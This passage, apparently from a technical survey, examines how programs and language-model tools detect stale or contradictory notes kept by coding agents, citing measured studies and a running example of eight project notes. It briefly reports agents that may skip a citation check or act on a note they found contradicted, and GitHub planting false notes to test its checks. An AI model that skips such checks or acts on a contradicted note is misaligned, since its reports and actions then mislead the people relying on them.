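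*Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) tested seven language models on a harder task, extracting who belonged to which club from scanned books. Recall was generally higher than precision, so the models added more wrong links than they missed correct ones. Some of these errors may have come from the scanning, which project notes don't need. But wrong links are worse than missing ones for a contradiction checker, because each one could cause a false alarm.

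Recall is hard to measure here too. *LKD-KGC* (2025) describes a system for extracting triples from technical documents. Two of its datasets had no prepared set of correct triples, so the researchers used another language model to judge precision and couldn't calculate recall.

A contradiction between translated claims can therefore mean that the notes disagree or that the translation is wrong. Some systems use contradictions to improve the translation. If the solver finds that a set of formulas can't all be true, it can pick out a smaller group that contradict each other, and the language model can retranslate those sentences. The translations may still be wrong even if the solver finds no contradiction.

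### The lint-ai tool

lint-ai is a tool designed for the whole process, from prose to contradiction. According to Lint-AI's *Lint AI*, it extracts entities and claims from each document, works out which documents use different words for the same concept, and builds a graph of facts. Each fact carries its source, time, confidence and status, such as "current" or "deprecated". The tool then looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and shifts in terminology, and passes suspicious cases to an AI reviewer.

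The documentation shows much less than this. Its four sample findings are a missing cross-reference, a page with few links, an unreachable page and an orphan, all covered by the checks of form in the previous section. Its example of name matching connects "group messages" with "group-messages" and "group_messages", which differ only in punctuation. Lint-AI gives no error rates for finding contradictions, so we can't tell how many it would miss or how many of its alarms would be false.

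### Writing the fields in the first place

A team can avoid translation for some claims by having agents fill in fields as they write. The agent that finishes task 14 knows the task number and can choose the state from a fixed list, so nobody has to recover either from a sentence later. Using fields also removes the problem of matching names, if the project keeps one list of component names and agents use it. Brunello and colleagues similarly recommend supplying the vocabulary together with the sentence when testing translation systems.

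Structured fields work best for claims that recur in the same form, such as task states, version numbers, deadlines and the command that runs the tests. A "storage" field for the queue could hold "Postgres", and a functional dependency would detect any current note with "Redis" in that field. The load test that led to the choice of Postgres is harder to fit into a field, and most teams would leave it as a sentence.

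## Checking a note against the project itself

The rules in the previous section compare notes with one another, so they miss a false note if nothing else in the records contradicts it. To find such a note, a program has to compare it with the project. According to Treude and Baltes, a program can check a claim about software if someone can turn the claim into a query on the software. For N1 ("run the tests with 'make test'"), the query could be whether the project's makefile, the file that defines what the "make" command can do, has an entry for "test". Someone renamed that entry to "check", so the program doesn't find it and raises an alarm.

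Most claims allow more than one query, and the queries differ in how much of the claim they cover.

| Question | How to answer it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the named thing exist? | Search the project for the file or name | The file is there, but its contents have changed |
| Does the command run? | Run it and see whether it reports an error | It runs, but doesn't do what the note describes |
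| Does the behaviour match? | Run a test of what the note describes | The test covers only some cases |
| Does the text still describe the code? | Have a language model or a person read both | The reader may misunderstand either one |

The questions lower in the table cover more of what a note means. They also cost more, and the answers become less certain.

### Searching for names

DOCER is a program that looks for outdated names in README files, the introductory pages of software projects. Treude and Baltes ran it on agents' instruction files without adapting it. The procedure has five steps:

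1. Download the project with its history.
2. Run a set of regular expressions (search patterns) over the current instruction file to extract everything that looks like a name from the code, such as a function, a constant or a file path.
3. Search for each name in the code as it stood when the instruction file first entered the project. The search skips README and instruction files, because otherwise a name could match the sentence it came from.
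4. Search for each name in the current code.
5. Classify the names. A name that is in the current code is valid. A name that was in the old code and is missing now is stale. A name that is in neither is noise, and the program discards it.

DOCER would classify the path in N2, src/auth/session.py, as valid, because the file is in both snapshots.

Treude and Baltes randomly sampled 356 projects with 612 instruction files. The patterns extracted 29,454 candidate names, of which 18,048 were in the code at the first snapshot. Of these, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared, including a library that one Microsoft project no longer used and a deleted conversion script. The stale names came from 82 projects, or 23.0% of the sample.

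One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 alarms by hand and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false and 6 were unclear. The false alarms came from patterns that also match ordinary English words, which appeared in the old code but not in the new. At least half of the 82 projects had only one alarm, so a single false alarm was often enough to count a project as affected, which makes the 23.0% figure too high.

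Another bias makes the 23.0% figure too low, because DOCER looks at only two snapshots of the project. Suppose the instruction file dates from January, an agent adds a function in February and mentions it in the file, and someone deletes the function in May. The function is in neither snapshot, so DOCER discards its name as noise. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the figure as a sign that the method works on these files, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

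### Names that were wrong from the start

DOCER also discards names that never existed. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) measured how much this matters by extracting 41,090 claims about files and folders from the instruction files of more than 3,000 projects and using a program to look for each path in its project. The program failed to find 2,182 of them (5.3%).

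Ghimire reviewed a random 180 of these alarms and judged 76 (42%) to be real errors. Many of the false alarms were paths outside the project, examples, or folders that the software creates when someone builds it. After correcting for false alarms, Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of the path claims were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the README files of the same projects.

They also traced each missing path through the project's history. About 80% had never existed while the claim was in the file, and the rest had existed and then disappeared. Alarms about paths that disappeared were nearly always correct (30 of 32 in the sample), while only 31% of alarms about paths that never existed were correct. The second group was so much larger that it still accounted for about 56% of the real errors. Some of these paths named folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and others seem to be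 invented. A checker that ignores paths that never existed, as DOCER does, raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than half of the errors.

### Running commands and tests

An executable check runs something and compares the result with the claim. For N3 ("Task 14 is done and all tests pass"), a program can run the tests. One test fails, so N3 is false whether or not task 14 is done. The check doesn't have to establish whether the tests passed when the agent wrote the note, because the next session will work with the code as it is now.

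A command can finish without an error and still not do what a note says. Suppose the made-up project has a folder called "test" but no entry for "test" in its makefile. Running "make test" would find the folder, print that there is nothing to do, and report success. A checker that looks only for errors would accept N1. Requiring the output to show that some tests ran would be safer.

Some commands are unsafe to run as a check. A note may say "deploy with scripts/deploy.sh", and running that script to test the note would release the software to the client. In such cases, a program can instead confirm that the script exists, or run it in an isolated copy of the project.

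Rules in instruction files can become executable checks too. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that splits an instruction file into separate rules, has a language model refine each one, and generates a Python program to enforce it. Rules about how the agent should work, such as which commands it may use, need a program that intercepts the agent's actions. Rules about the code can be checked by analysing the files alone. When someone edits the instruction file, the system regenerates only the checks for the rules that changed.

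Ghimire and Damian tested rules about which parts of the code in real projects may import (load and use) which others. A keyword search found 1,645 sentences, and a language model with human review identified 357 of them as rules of this kind. Only 176 of those could be turned into queries. Many of the others named parts of the system that nobody could match to a folder. Some of the 176 sentences contained more than one rule, so the final set had 184 rules.

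The program found that 51 of these rules were already broken on the day they were written. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of the 51. Most of the false alarms arose because the program's version of the rule didn't match the original sentence or left out an exception, which is the translation problem from the previous section. The program also missed violations in 5 of the 40 rules sampled from those it had passed.

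A broken rule is harder to interpret than a missing file. One instruction file forbids a certain JSON library in business code, but 107 imports broke this rule both when someone wrote it and at the end of the study. Another forbids a user-interface library because the team is "actively removing it", and the number of offending imports fell from 132 to 74. The second rule describes a goal the team is working toward. A program can count the violations, but the team has to decide whether to change the code or the rule.

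### Testing whether the behaviour matches

Where no test exists for a claim, a language model can write one. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) does this for descriptions of single functions. One example is a widely used function that checks whether a text starts with any of several given words. Its description wrongly said that capital letters made no difference. Another function does the comparison, so the mistake is easy to miss when reading the code. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, usually reported no mismatch when asked.

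CASCADE has a language model list the behaviours the description specifies and write a test for each. For this function, a test might check that "HELLO world!" counts as starting with "hello". If every test passes, the tool reports nothing. If one fails, either the code differs from the description or the model wrote a bad test. To decide which, the tool has the model write a new version of the function from the description alone and runs the same tests on it. It raises an alarm only if some test fails on the real code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse.

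The researchers collected 71 descriptions that developers had later corrected and 814 that matched their code. On a set with equal numbers of both, 88% of CASCADE's alarms were right, but it found only 21% of the mismatches. Without the second version of the function, it found 59% of the mismatches, but only 60% of its alarms were right.

Asking a language model directly did much worse. Precision was 53% when the question was whether the code and the description were consistent, and 56% when it was whether there was an inconsistency. Flagging functions at random would have given 50%. The model reported a mismatch more often when asked about consistency, because it then objected to matters of style.

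These figures fall when mismatches are rare, as the first section showed. With one mismatch for every nine correct descriptions, precision dropped to 39% for CASCADE and to between 10% and 20% for the direct questions. Results from real software look similar. In the nine projects where Kiecker and colleagues list findings, 30 of the 74 alarms were right, and 17 of those 30 were too minor to report. Developers have fixed 10 of the other 13.

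### Reading the text against the code

READU, a tool from Baek, Krampf and Pradel, drops the requirement for a test and has language models read the documentation alongside the code. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, describe how it handles each new commit:

1. A single call to a model discards commits that are unlikely to make any documentation wrong.
2. One agent compares the documentation with the rest of the project, and another compares it with outside facts, such as whether a download link still works.
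3. Another call to the model removes duplicate and doubtful alarms.
4. An agent writes a correction for each remaining alarm.

The researchers ran it on 6,000 commits from six well-known projects, including Linux. Of the 325 alarms it raised, 244 (75%) were correct. With an open-weight model, checking a commit took 47 seconds and cost less than a cent on average. The researchers reported 66 faults to the projects, and maintainers have confirmed 44.

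Of the 81 false alarms, 32 were about discrepancies that predated the commit. The researchers counted these as false alarms because they were looking for new faults, but a team checking its notes would want to know about old ones too. If all 32 were real, the precision would be 85%. In 18 of the 81, the agent misread the code, and in 14 it objected to a list or example that the writer had left incomplete on purpose.

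DOCER found no true faults in the same 6,000 commits. It can only detect names that disappear, and many of READU's findings involve names that still exist. For example, one document gave a fixed 30 steps for generating an image, while the code used 9 by default.

Baek and colleagues don't report recall, but two other agent tools they tested found 34 and 44 faults that no other agent tool found. READU therefore missed at least 78 faults, so its recall was at most 76%.

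### Copilot's notes with citations

All of these tools have to work out which part of the project a sentence is about. GitHub's Copilot avoids this problem by having the agent record that part when it writes the note. GitHub announced the feature in January 2026. Agents check the notes against the current code before using them, and the notes expire after 28 days.

GitHub explains that each note has a subject, a fact, a reason and a list of citations, which are file names with line numbers. In its example, the fact is that a version number must be the same in three places, and the citations are the three lines that contain it. A prompt tells the agent to look up the cited lines before it applies a note, and encourages it to save a corrected version if the code contradicts the note or a cited line doesn't exist. If the cited lines support the note and it is useful, the agent saves it again,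 which renews its date.

GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the notes in the background. It decided against this because of the cost and because agents would still need to resolve differences when they read the notes.

To test the checks, GitHub planted notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents checked the citations in all test cases, found the contradictions and corrected the notes. It did not publish how many notes it planted, in how many projects, or how often agents rejected true notes. The planted notes were fairly easy to catch because their citations gave them no support. A false note that cites a relevant file would be harder to catch. Planted notes also raise problems that citations don't solve.

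GitHub also ran A/B tests of agents with and without the notes. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with notes and 83% without. For the agent that reviews code, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with notes and 75% without. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.00001), although GitHub gives no sample sizes. The tests show that notes help, but not how much the checks contribute, because GitHub published no comparison with notes that agents use without checking.

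The feature has changed since January. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers in March, and project owners can review and delete the stored facts or turn the feature off for their project. The 28-day limit now applies only to notes that go unused (see the first section). According to documentation from June, when the feature was still in preview, the timer may restart each time an agent checks and uses a note.

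The June documentation also describes notes about a user's preferences, which can cite the user's own words. Copilot's agent checks facts about a project by looking up the cited code, but for preferences GitHub says it "uses its best judgment", because there is no code to look up.

The check is also an instruction to a language model, so the agent may skip it. An agent that finds a mismatch may also follow the note anyway. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines this second problem for instruction files.

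### When to check

Copilot checks notes when an agent is about to use them. A team can also check a note when an agent writes it, or whenever the project changes.

Checking a note at the time of writing catches the claims that were wrong from the start, which were more than half of the wrong paths in Ghimire and Damian's study. It would catch an even larger share of the broken rules, since their program flagged 51 rules on the day someone wrote them and only 4 more later. Mistakes are also easiest to correct at this point, because the agent still has the relevant files at hand.

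But a note that passes can become stale soon afterwards. Of the path claims that went stale, half did so within 20 days of being written, and about a third within a week. By the end of the study, 706 of the 1,151 stale claims had been fixed, most in the same commit that moved or deleted the path. The other 445 were still there, typically about two months after the path had gone. Ghimire and Damian conclude that people and agents usually fix a stale claim along with the code or not at all. The commit is therefore a good time for a warning, and READU runs then.

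A check that runs on a shared project's commits can't reach the many memory files kept on users' own machines. It also won't run when an outside fact changes without a commit, as when a website removes a download page.

Checking a note when the agent reads it covers both cases, because it compares the note with the current state of the project. However, every session repeats the work. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a version that takes less work. At the start of a session, a program looks through recent commits and warns the agent if someone has changed part of the code without updating its specification. In that project, outdated documents had at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes, and the errors were found only in testing.

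Even a check at the time of reading can be too early, because a file may change after the agent has read it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested this in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* with 40 questions whose answers were in a folder of documents. They altered a fact in one or more documents, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original, so an agent that relied on what it had read would give the wrong answer. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly under four ways of handling the change.

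| What happens after the file changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent gets a message that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent has to look at the exact changes before it answers | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A program corrects or removes the old text in the agent's context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The message helped mainly when the agent reread a file after receiving it. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Making the agent look at the changes worked better, but used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as correcting the context.

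Concord, the program in the last row, records which file and lines each piece of text came from. When an edit touches those lines, Concord updates the text if the change is small. If the change is larger, it removes the text and tells the agent to read the file again. The same method could work for notes that cite their sources, as Copilot's do. Liu and colleagues point out that Concord doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already based on the old text. Most project records are summaries, plans or decisions, so a status note based on outdated text would stay wrong even after Concord had corrected the text.

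### The eight notes

The table applies the simplest useful query to each of the eight notes.

| Note | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Does the makefile have an entry for "test"? | Alarm |
| N2 | Does src/auth/session.py exist? | Pass |
| N3 | Do all the tests pass? | Alarm |
| N4 | None in the code | Not checked |
| N5 | Does the release script pass verification now? | Pass, unless the verification program looks up revoked keys |
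| N6 | Is K1 on the list of revoked keys? | Pass |
| N7 | None for the reason | Not checked |
| N8 | None | Not checked |

Both alarms are correct, so precision is 100%. They catch two of the five faulty notes, so recall is 40%. N2 passes because the file still exists, though the login code has moved. If a language model also read the file and found no login code in it, recall would rise to 60%. N5 passes because the signature on the script is still mathematically correct, and nothing in the program connects it with the revoked key.

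A program can query the project to confirm that the queue uses Postgres, as N7 says, but no query can confirm the reason for the choice. A new load test on Redis wouldn't show what happened in the old one or why the team made its decision.

N8 has no query because the client's wishes are not in the project. A careless checker might instead look at the code to see whether retries stop after three attempts. If an earlier session has already acted on N8, retries do stop there, and the note appears to be correct.

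## Finding contradictions between notes written in prose

The code can't show whether N8 is true, but another note might. If a later session saved the minutes of a call in which the client asked for five attempts, N8 and the minutes couldn't both be right, and a program could discover that by reading only the notes. The rules for structured claims would work only if someone had put both notes into matching fields, but a language model can compare the sentences as the agents wrote them.

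Most systems that do this follow the same steps:

1. Split each note into claims. N3 becomes "Task 14 is done" and "All tests pass".
2. For each claim, retrieve other claims that might conflict with it.
3. Have a language model read each pair and decide whether one claim supports the other, refutes it, or does neither. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI).
4. Report the pairs in which one claim refutes the other.

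Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, define formally what such a search is for. Let C be a corpus (a collection of documents) and let f be a short statement from one of them that a reader can check by itself. Then:

f is inconsistent with C if C contains a set of documents E such that NLI(E, f) = Refutes

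A checker needs only one refuting passage to show that a claim f is inconsistent with the collection E, but to show that f is consistent, it has to search all of E and find nothing that refutes it. Several documents in E may also refute f only in combination.

Rules can't be true or false, so they need a different definition of contradiction. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts two rules as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no course of action satisfies both. R1 (merge if the tests pass) and R3 (ask the client before merging a login change) meet this definition.

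Splitting notes into claims can itself introduce errors. Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, split Wikipedia passages into claims, and a simple filter then picked out 1,880 that looked inconsistent. People compared these with the original passages and kept only 955. Badly extracted claims are probably more likely to look inconsistent, so they may make up much less than half of all claims, but a contradiction checker will still encounter them often.

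### Comparing every pair

The simplest approach compares every claim with every other, without retrieval. A folder with 300 claims has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Suppose 10 of these are real contradictions, and the model finds 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other pairs. It finds 9 contradictions and raises about 448 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are correct.

A 1% false-alarm rate would be a good result for a language model. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini detected conflicts in evidence it was given with 90% recall and 97% precision, and raised a false alarm on just under 4% of the cases without a conflict. The precision was so high because more than half of the test cases contained a conflict. At the same error rates, precision would be far lower in the folder of notes, where only one pair in 4,485 conflicts.

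### Retrieving the likely conflicts first

Retrieval reduces the number of pairs to compare. A program turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then finds each claim's ten nearest neighbours. For 300 claims, that gives 3,000 pairs, some of them duplicates because two claims are often among each other's nearest neighbours. If duplicates are as common as in Sami and colleagues' data, removing them leaves about 2,100 pairs.

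Retrieval will miss some real contradictions. The table assumes that it returns 8 of the 10 and that the model recognises 90% of those.

| Method | Pairs compared | Contradictions found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, 1% false-alarm rate | 44,850 | 9 | 448 | 2% |
| Ten candidates per claim, 1% rate | 2,100 | 7 | 21 | 25% |
| Ten candidates per claim, GPT-5.4-mini's rate | 2,100 | 7 | 78 | 8% |

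Retrieval cuts the work by 95%, and the saving grows with the collection because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of claims. Its effect on precision is less certain, because retrieved pairs are about similar things and a model is most likely to misjudge those. If all 448 false alarms came from pairs that retrieval would have picked, it would remove none of them.

To measure how many contradictions retrieval misses, Sami and colleagues planted 100 in a local government's personnel policies and 50 in a university's. With ten candidates per clause, the search retrieved 73% of the local government's contradictions and 96% of the university's. With fifty candidates, it retrieved 92% and 100%, but the model then had about five times as many pairs to read.

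Two techniques helped the program find more contradictions. In the first, a language model wrote a sentence of context in front of each clause before the program computed its embedding, because a clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about holidays or overtime. With twenty candidates, this raised the share of contradictions found from 74% to 98% in the university's policies, but only from 80% to 81% in the government's. In the second, a model wrote an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and the program favoured candidates that resembled the imaginary one, because a contradicting clause may be on the same subject but worded differently. This raised the share from 81% to 88% in the government's policies.

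### What the full procedure found

The search produced about 31,000 candidate pairs from the government's 1,755 clauses. A small model flagged 490 of them as plausible contradictions, including 92 of the 100 planted ones. GPT-5.1 then judged each flagged pair, either from the two clauses alone or with the five clauses before and after each clause.

| Collection | What GPT-5.1 read | Planted contradictions found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
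|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The two clauses | 81 of 100 | 29 | 74% | 81% |
| Government | The clauses and the text around them | 76 of 100 | 5 | 94% | 76% |
| University | The two clauses | 43 of 50 | 29 | 60% | 86% |
| University | The clauses and the text around them | 43 of 50 | 6 | 88% | 86% |

The surrounding text helped mainly because policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Letting the model search for more text on its own made the results worse. Sami and colleagues suggest that it found unrelated passages that seemed to resolve the conflict.

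Precision would be lower than this in ordinary use. Planted contradictions were far more common than real ones are likely to be, and the researchers didn't count an alarm as false if it paired a planted clause with an unrelated one. In a federal personnel manual with 2,449 clauses and nothing planted in it, 30 candidates led to two real conflicts. The university's policies contained three conflicts that nobody had planted, including one between two policies that name different forms for reporting discrimination.

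Recall may also be lower for project records, which are spread over many files. In the government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a single document, but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues at Stanford looked for naturally occurring contradictions in Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, is an agent that alternates between searching Wikipedia and judging what it has found. It can also look up whether two similar names refer to the same thing, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. It scores each fact from 0 to 1 for how likely the fact is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia.

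The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in Wikipedia, a precision of 52%. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Since CLAIRE must have missed some, the researchers treat 3.3% as a lower bound on the share of inconsistent facts.

They also built a test set called WikiCollide, with 955 facts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. They compared CLAIRE with two simpler systems, one that gives a model all the retrieved passages at once and one that gives it one passage at a time. Their main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random scores would get 50% and a perfect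 system 100%.

CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 73.0% and 72.2% for the simpler systems. All three used GPT-4o. CLAIRE did much worse with o3-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on the data set aside for tuning. On the test data, CLAIRE classified about 69% of the facts correctly, while a system that called every fact consistent would have been right about 59% of the time. The test is harder than everyday use because the filter had already removed the facts that were obviously fine. But AUROC doesn't depend on how common inconsistencies are, so a team can't use it to predict how many false alarms it would see.

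CLAIRE was more useful as an aid for people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent 30 minutes checking one article with it and 30 minutes checking another without it. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the editors came across more real ones than they would in a typical article.

These models are old, and GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that newer ones are much better at judging evidence that someone has already collected. But the tests use different data, so the results aren't directly comparable.

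### Asking a model to read everything

Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick whole policy documents, one at a time, and asked them to find any contradictions. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they flagged were real.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, using 891 documents of about 38 sentences each, half of them with one inconsistent sentence. GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the inconsistent documents and about 30% of the consistent ones. At those rates, checking 100 notes, 5 of them inconsistent, would produce about 4 correct alarms and 28 false ones.

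Tan and colleagues point out that detecting a contradiction is of little use unless the sentence at fault is also identified. Their method asks a model to name the inconsistent sentences, removes them, and asks again until the model finds no more. Finally, it asks the model which of the named sentences are really inconsistent. This improved the model's choice of sentences, but not its judgement of whether a document contained a contradiction.

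Agents that review documents as part of a larger job do much worse. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 73 conflicts by changing numbers in 11 collections of legal documents, then had agents write reports on anything worrying they found. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, and nobody told them specifically to look for conflicting numbers. An agent working alone came across both numbers in 50% of cases but flagged only 16% of the conflicts.

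Splitting the work among several agents had mixed effects. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, the group came across both numbers in 69% of cases but flagged only 13% of the conflicts. The readers often left a number out of their reports because it looked unremarkable in their own documents, so the lead agent couldn't compare the two. The group flagged 34% of the conflicts when one reader had seen both numbers, and 10% when different readers had seen them. The best overall result, 24%, came from letting the lead agent read documents itself and decide whether to delegate. A team that divides its notes among several agents for review should therefore let their reading overlap, or retrieve pairs of notes that are likely to conflict and show both notes to the same agent.

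### Checks on agents' own files

Karpathy's instructions for a folder of notes that an agent maintains include a periodic "lint" pass. The agent looks for pages that contradict each other and claims that newer sources have replaced, as well as the orphaned pages and missing links that ordinary linters find. Karpathy published the idea in April 2026 without any measurements.

Commenters worried about the cost of checking a large collection this way, and one described a cheaper arrangement. For each new source, the agent edits about 8 to 15 pages and compares the new claims only with those pages. It rates each contradiction as soft, a mismatch of scope, or hard. A short script that uses no language model searches the files for unresolved hard contradictions and blocks further changes until the commenter has dealt with them. A periodic pass rereads the changed pages and the pages linked to them.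 The commenter acknowledges that this misses contradictions between old pages that are never reviewed together, so an occasional full pass is still necessary.

OpenAI's cleanup agent compares documentation with the code's behaviour, so it finds contradictions between documents only indirectly. If two documents disagree about what the code does, at least one of them is wrong. According to Lopopolo, the agent runs regularly and proposes its corrections as changes to the project. Other background agents look for code that breaks the team's written principles, a job that used to take the team every Friday. Lopopolo doesn't report how often the agent's corrections are wrong or how many stale documents it misses.

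*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) uses two methods to analyse the system prompts of three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a vendor gives its agent. It resembles an instruction file, but people at the vendor maintain it.

The first analysis covered only Claude Code. Mason divided its prompt into 56 blocks, labelled each by hand with its subject and whether it commanded or prohibited something, and checked pairs of blocks against five rules. Comparing only blocks with a shared subject reduced the number of checks from roughly 15,700 to between 100 and 200. Mason found 21 problems, four of them direct contradictions. All four arose because two passages require the agent to use its to-do list all the time and two others prohibit using it while saving or submitting changes. Most of the rest were instructions repeated in slightly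 different words. Mason says a program could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model, but it would need the hand-written labels.

In the second analysis, language models read each prompt with the vague instruction to note anything interesting, and each model received the earlier models' findings. This produced 152 findings and cost 27 cents. The models rated 41 of the findings as merely "curious", so the total isn't a count of contradictions. Mason reviewed all the findings but doesn't say how many were wrong, and never ran the agents to see whether the problems affected their behaviour.

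When Gemini CLI condenses a long conversation, it loses preferences that the user has saved because the summary format has no field for them. This finding has some outside support, since Google reported and fixed a bug in the same part of the program. Mason describes the finding as independently confirmed, but Google's bug was an endless loop, and by Mason's own account the fix didn't address the missing field.

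### A geometric test for contradictions

SuperLocalMemory is a memory store for agents that looks for contradictions without using a language model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3*, claims that a test from algebraic topology corresponds "precisely" to genuine contradictions. The test treats each context, such as a project or a conversation, as a point in a network, and links contexts that share memories. Each context u has an embedding f(u). Each link from u to v has a map ρ, which converts an embedding from the first context into the form expected in the second. The disagreement on the link is:

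ρ(f(u)) − f(v)

The test uses the first cohomology group, H¹, which is zero if every pattern of disagreements could arise from some choice of embeddings and non-zero otherwise. Bhardwaj treats a non-zero H¹ as a genuine contradiction.

But H¹ depends only on the links and the maps, not on the embeddings the agent has stored. With two contexts and one link, any disagreement *d* can arise, because f(v) could equal ρ(f(u)) − *d*. H¹ is therefore zero, even if the two contexts contradict each other. If three contexts are linked in a triangle by maps that leave embeddings unchanged, the disagreements around the triangle always add up to zero, so some patterns of disagreement are impossible. H¹ is then non-zero, even if all three contexts contain the same memory.

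In practice, the program uses a simpler score. It adds up the squared lengths of the disagreements and divides by the sum of the squared lengths of the embeddings. If the result is above 0.45, it marks the newer memory as replacing the older one. Take two contexts with embeddings *a* and *b* of length 1, and a map that leaves them unchanged. The score is then:

|a − b|² / (|a|² + |b|²) = (2 − 2 cos θ) / 2 = 1 − cos θ

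Here cos θ is the usual measure of how similar two embeddings are, with 1 for identical ones. The program would flag any two memories whose similarity fell below 0.55, whether or not they contradicted each other. "Retries stop after three attempts" and "Retries stop after five attempts" do contradict each other, but their embeddings are likely to be very similar, so the program would miss the contradiction.

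Bhardwaj tested the program only by how well the memory store answers 81 questions about a long conversation. Without the contradiction check, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.7%, a difference of about one question and well within the margin of error. Bhardwaj notes that these conversations contain few real contradictions. He didn't measure how many contradictions the program finds or how many of those it flags are real.

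### Why pairs are hard to judge

Bhardwaj's example of a contradiction is "the API uses REST" in one project and "the API uses GraphQL" in another (REST and GraphQL are two ways for programs to request data). If the projects have separate APIs, both notes are true. Language models also mistake differences of scope like this one for contradictions, and they make the same mistake with shared names. One Wikipedia article gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859 and another gives it as 1805, but the articles refer to a son and his father. Semnani and colleagues report that all their systems often confused people or things with the same name.

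Notes written at different times can also seem to contradict each other. "The latest release is 2.3" and "The latest release is 2.4" may both have been true when agents wrote them. Splitting a note into separate claims can make this worse if the claims don't keep the note's date. When notes do conflict, someone still has to decide which one to keep.

Numbers accounted for 55% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, and in 23% the two figures differed by one. Small differences are easy to overlook, but they can be harmless. One article says that a five-cent subway fare in 1904 was worth $2 in 2023 money, and another puts it at $1.70. The labellers didn't count this as inconsistent, since the first figure could be rounded. Other inconsistencies can only be found by calculation. One article says that the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, and another says that he was born in 1902, which would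 make him 34.

The hardest conflicts to find involve three or more claims. One Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. According to a second article, the sentence is on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Neither of these contradicts the first by itself, so comparing claims in pairs misses the conflict.

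Sometimes two notes conflict only because of a fact that neither states. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memories, includes pairs in which a new statement invalidates an old one in this way. The new statement may not mention the old one's subject or use any of its wording. For example, "the client has moved to Singapore" could make "call the client at 4 p.m. London time" useless. These two notes share little apart from the client, so a search for similar text may never pair them.

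### N5 and N6

In the made-up project, for example, N5 records that the release script passed verification, and N6 records that someone revoked key K1. Both are true, so they don't contradict each other, and a correct checker should return "neither".

The conflict appears only when a later session concludes from N5 that the script is safe to release. It involves four claims:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
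| The signature on the release script comes from K1. | No note |
| Someone has revoked K1. | N6 |
| A script is not safe to release if its signature comes from a revoked key. | No note |
| The release script is safe to release. | The later session's conclusion from N5 |

These four claims can't all be true, but any three of them can. N5 isn't one of them, and two of them aren't in any note. A language model might still flag N5 and N6 if it guessed that K1 had signed the script. The guess would be right here, but a model that guesses this readily would also flag scripts that other keys had signed.

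The eight notes make 28 pairs, and only N3 and N4 conflict as written. Precision is therefore 50% and recall 20%, the same as for the rule that each task has one state. The language model can find this conflict without any fields, and it would also find the one between N8 and the minutes of the client's call if an agent had saved the minutes.

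## Tracking what each note rests on

The contradiction checker didn't flag N5 and N6 because the notes don't include the fact that key K1 signed the release script. The agent that ran the verification could have recorded this, since a verification program can report which key it used. A program could then connect the revocation of K1 with N5 without reading either sentence.

Programs that keep such links date from the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described a system that attaches justifications to the beliefs of a reasoning program. When one belief changes, the system rechecks whether the beliefs that depend on it still have support.

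### Nodes and justifications

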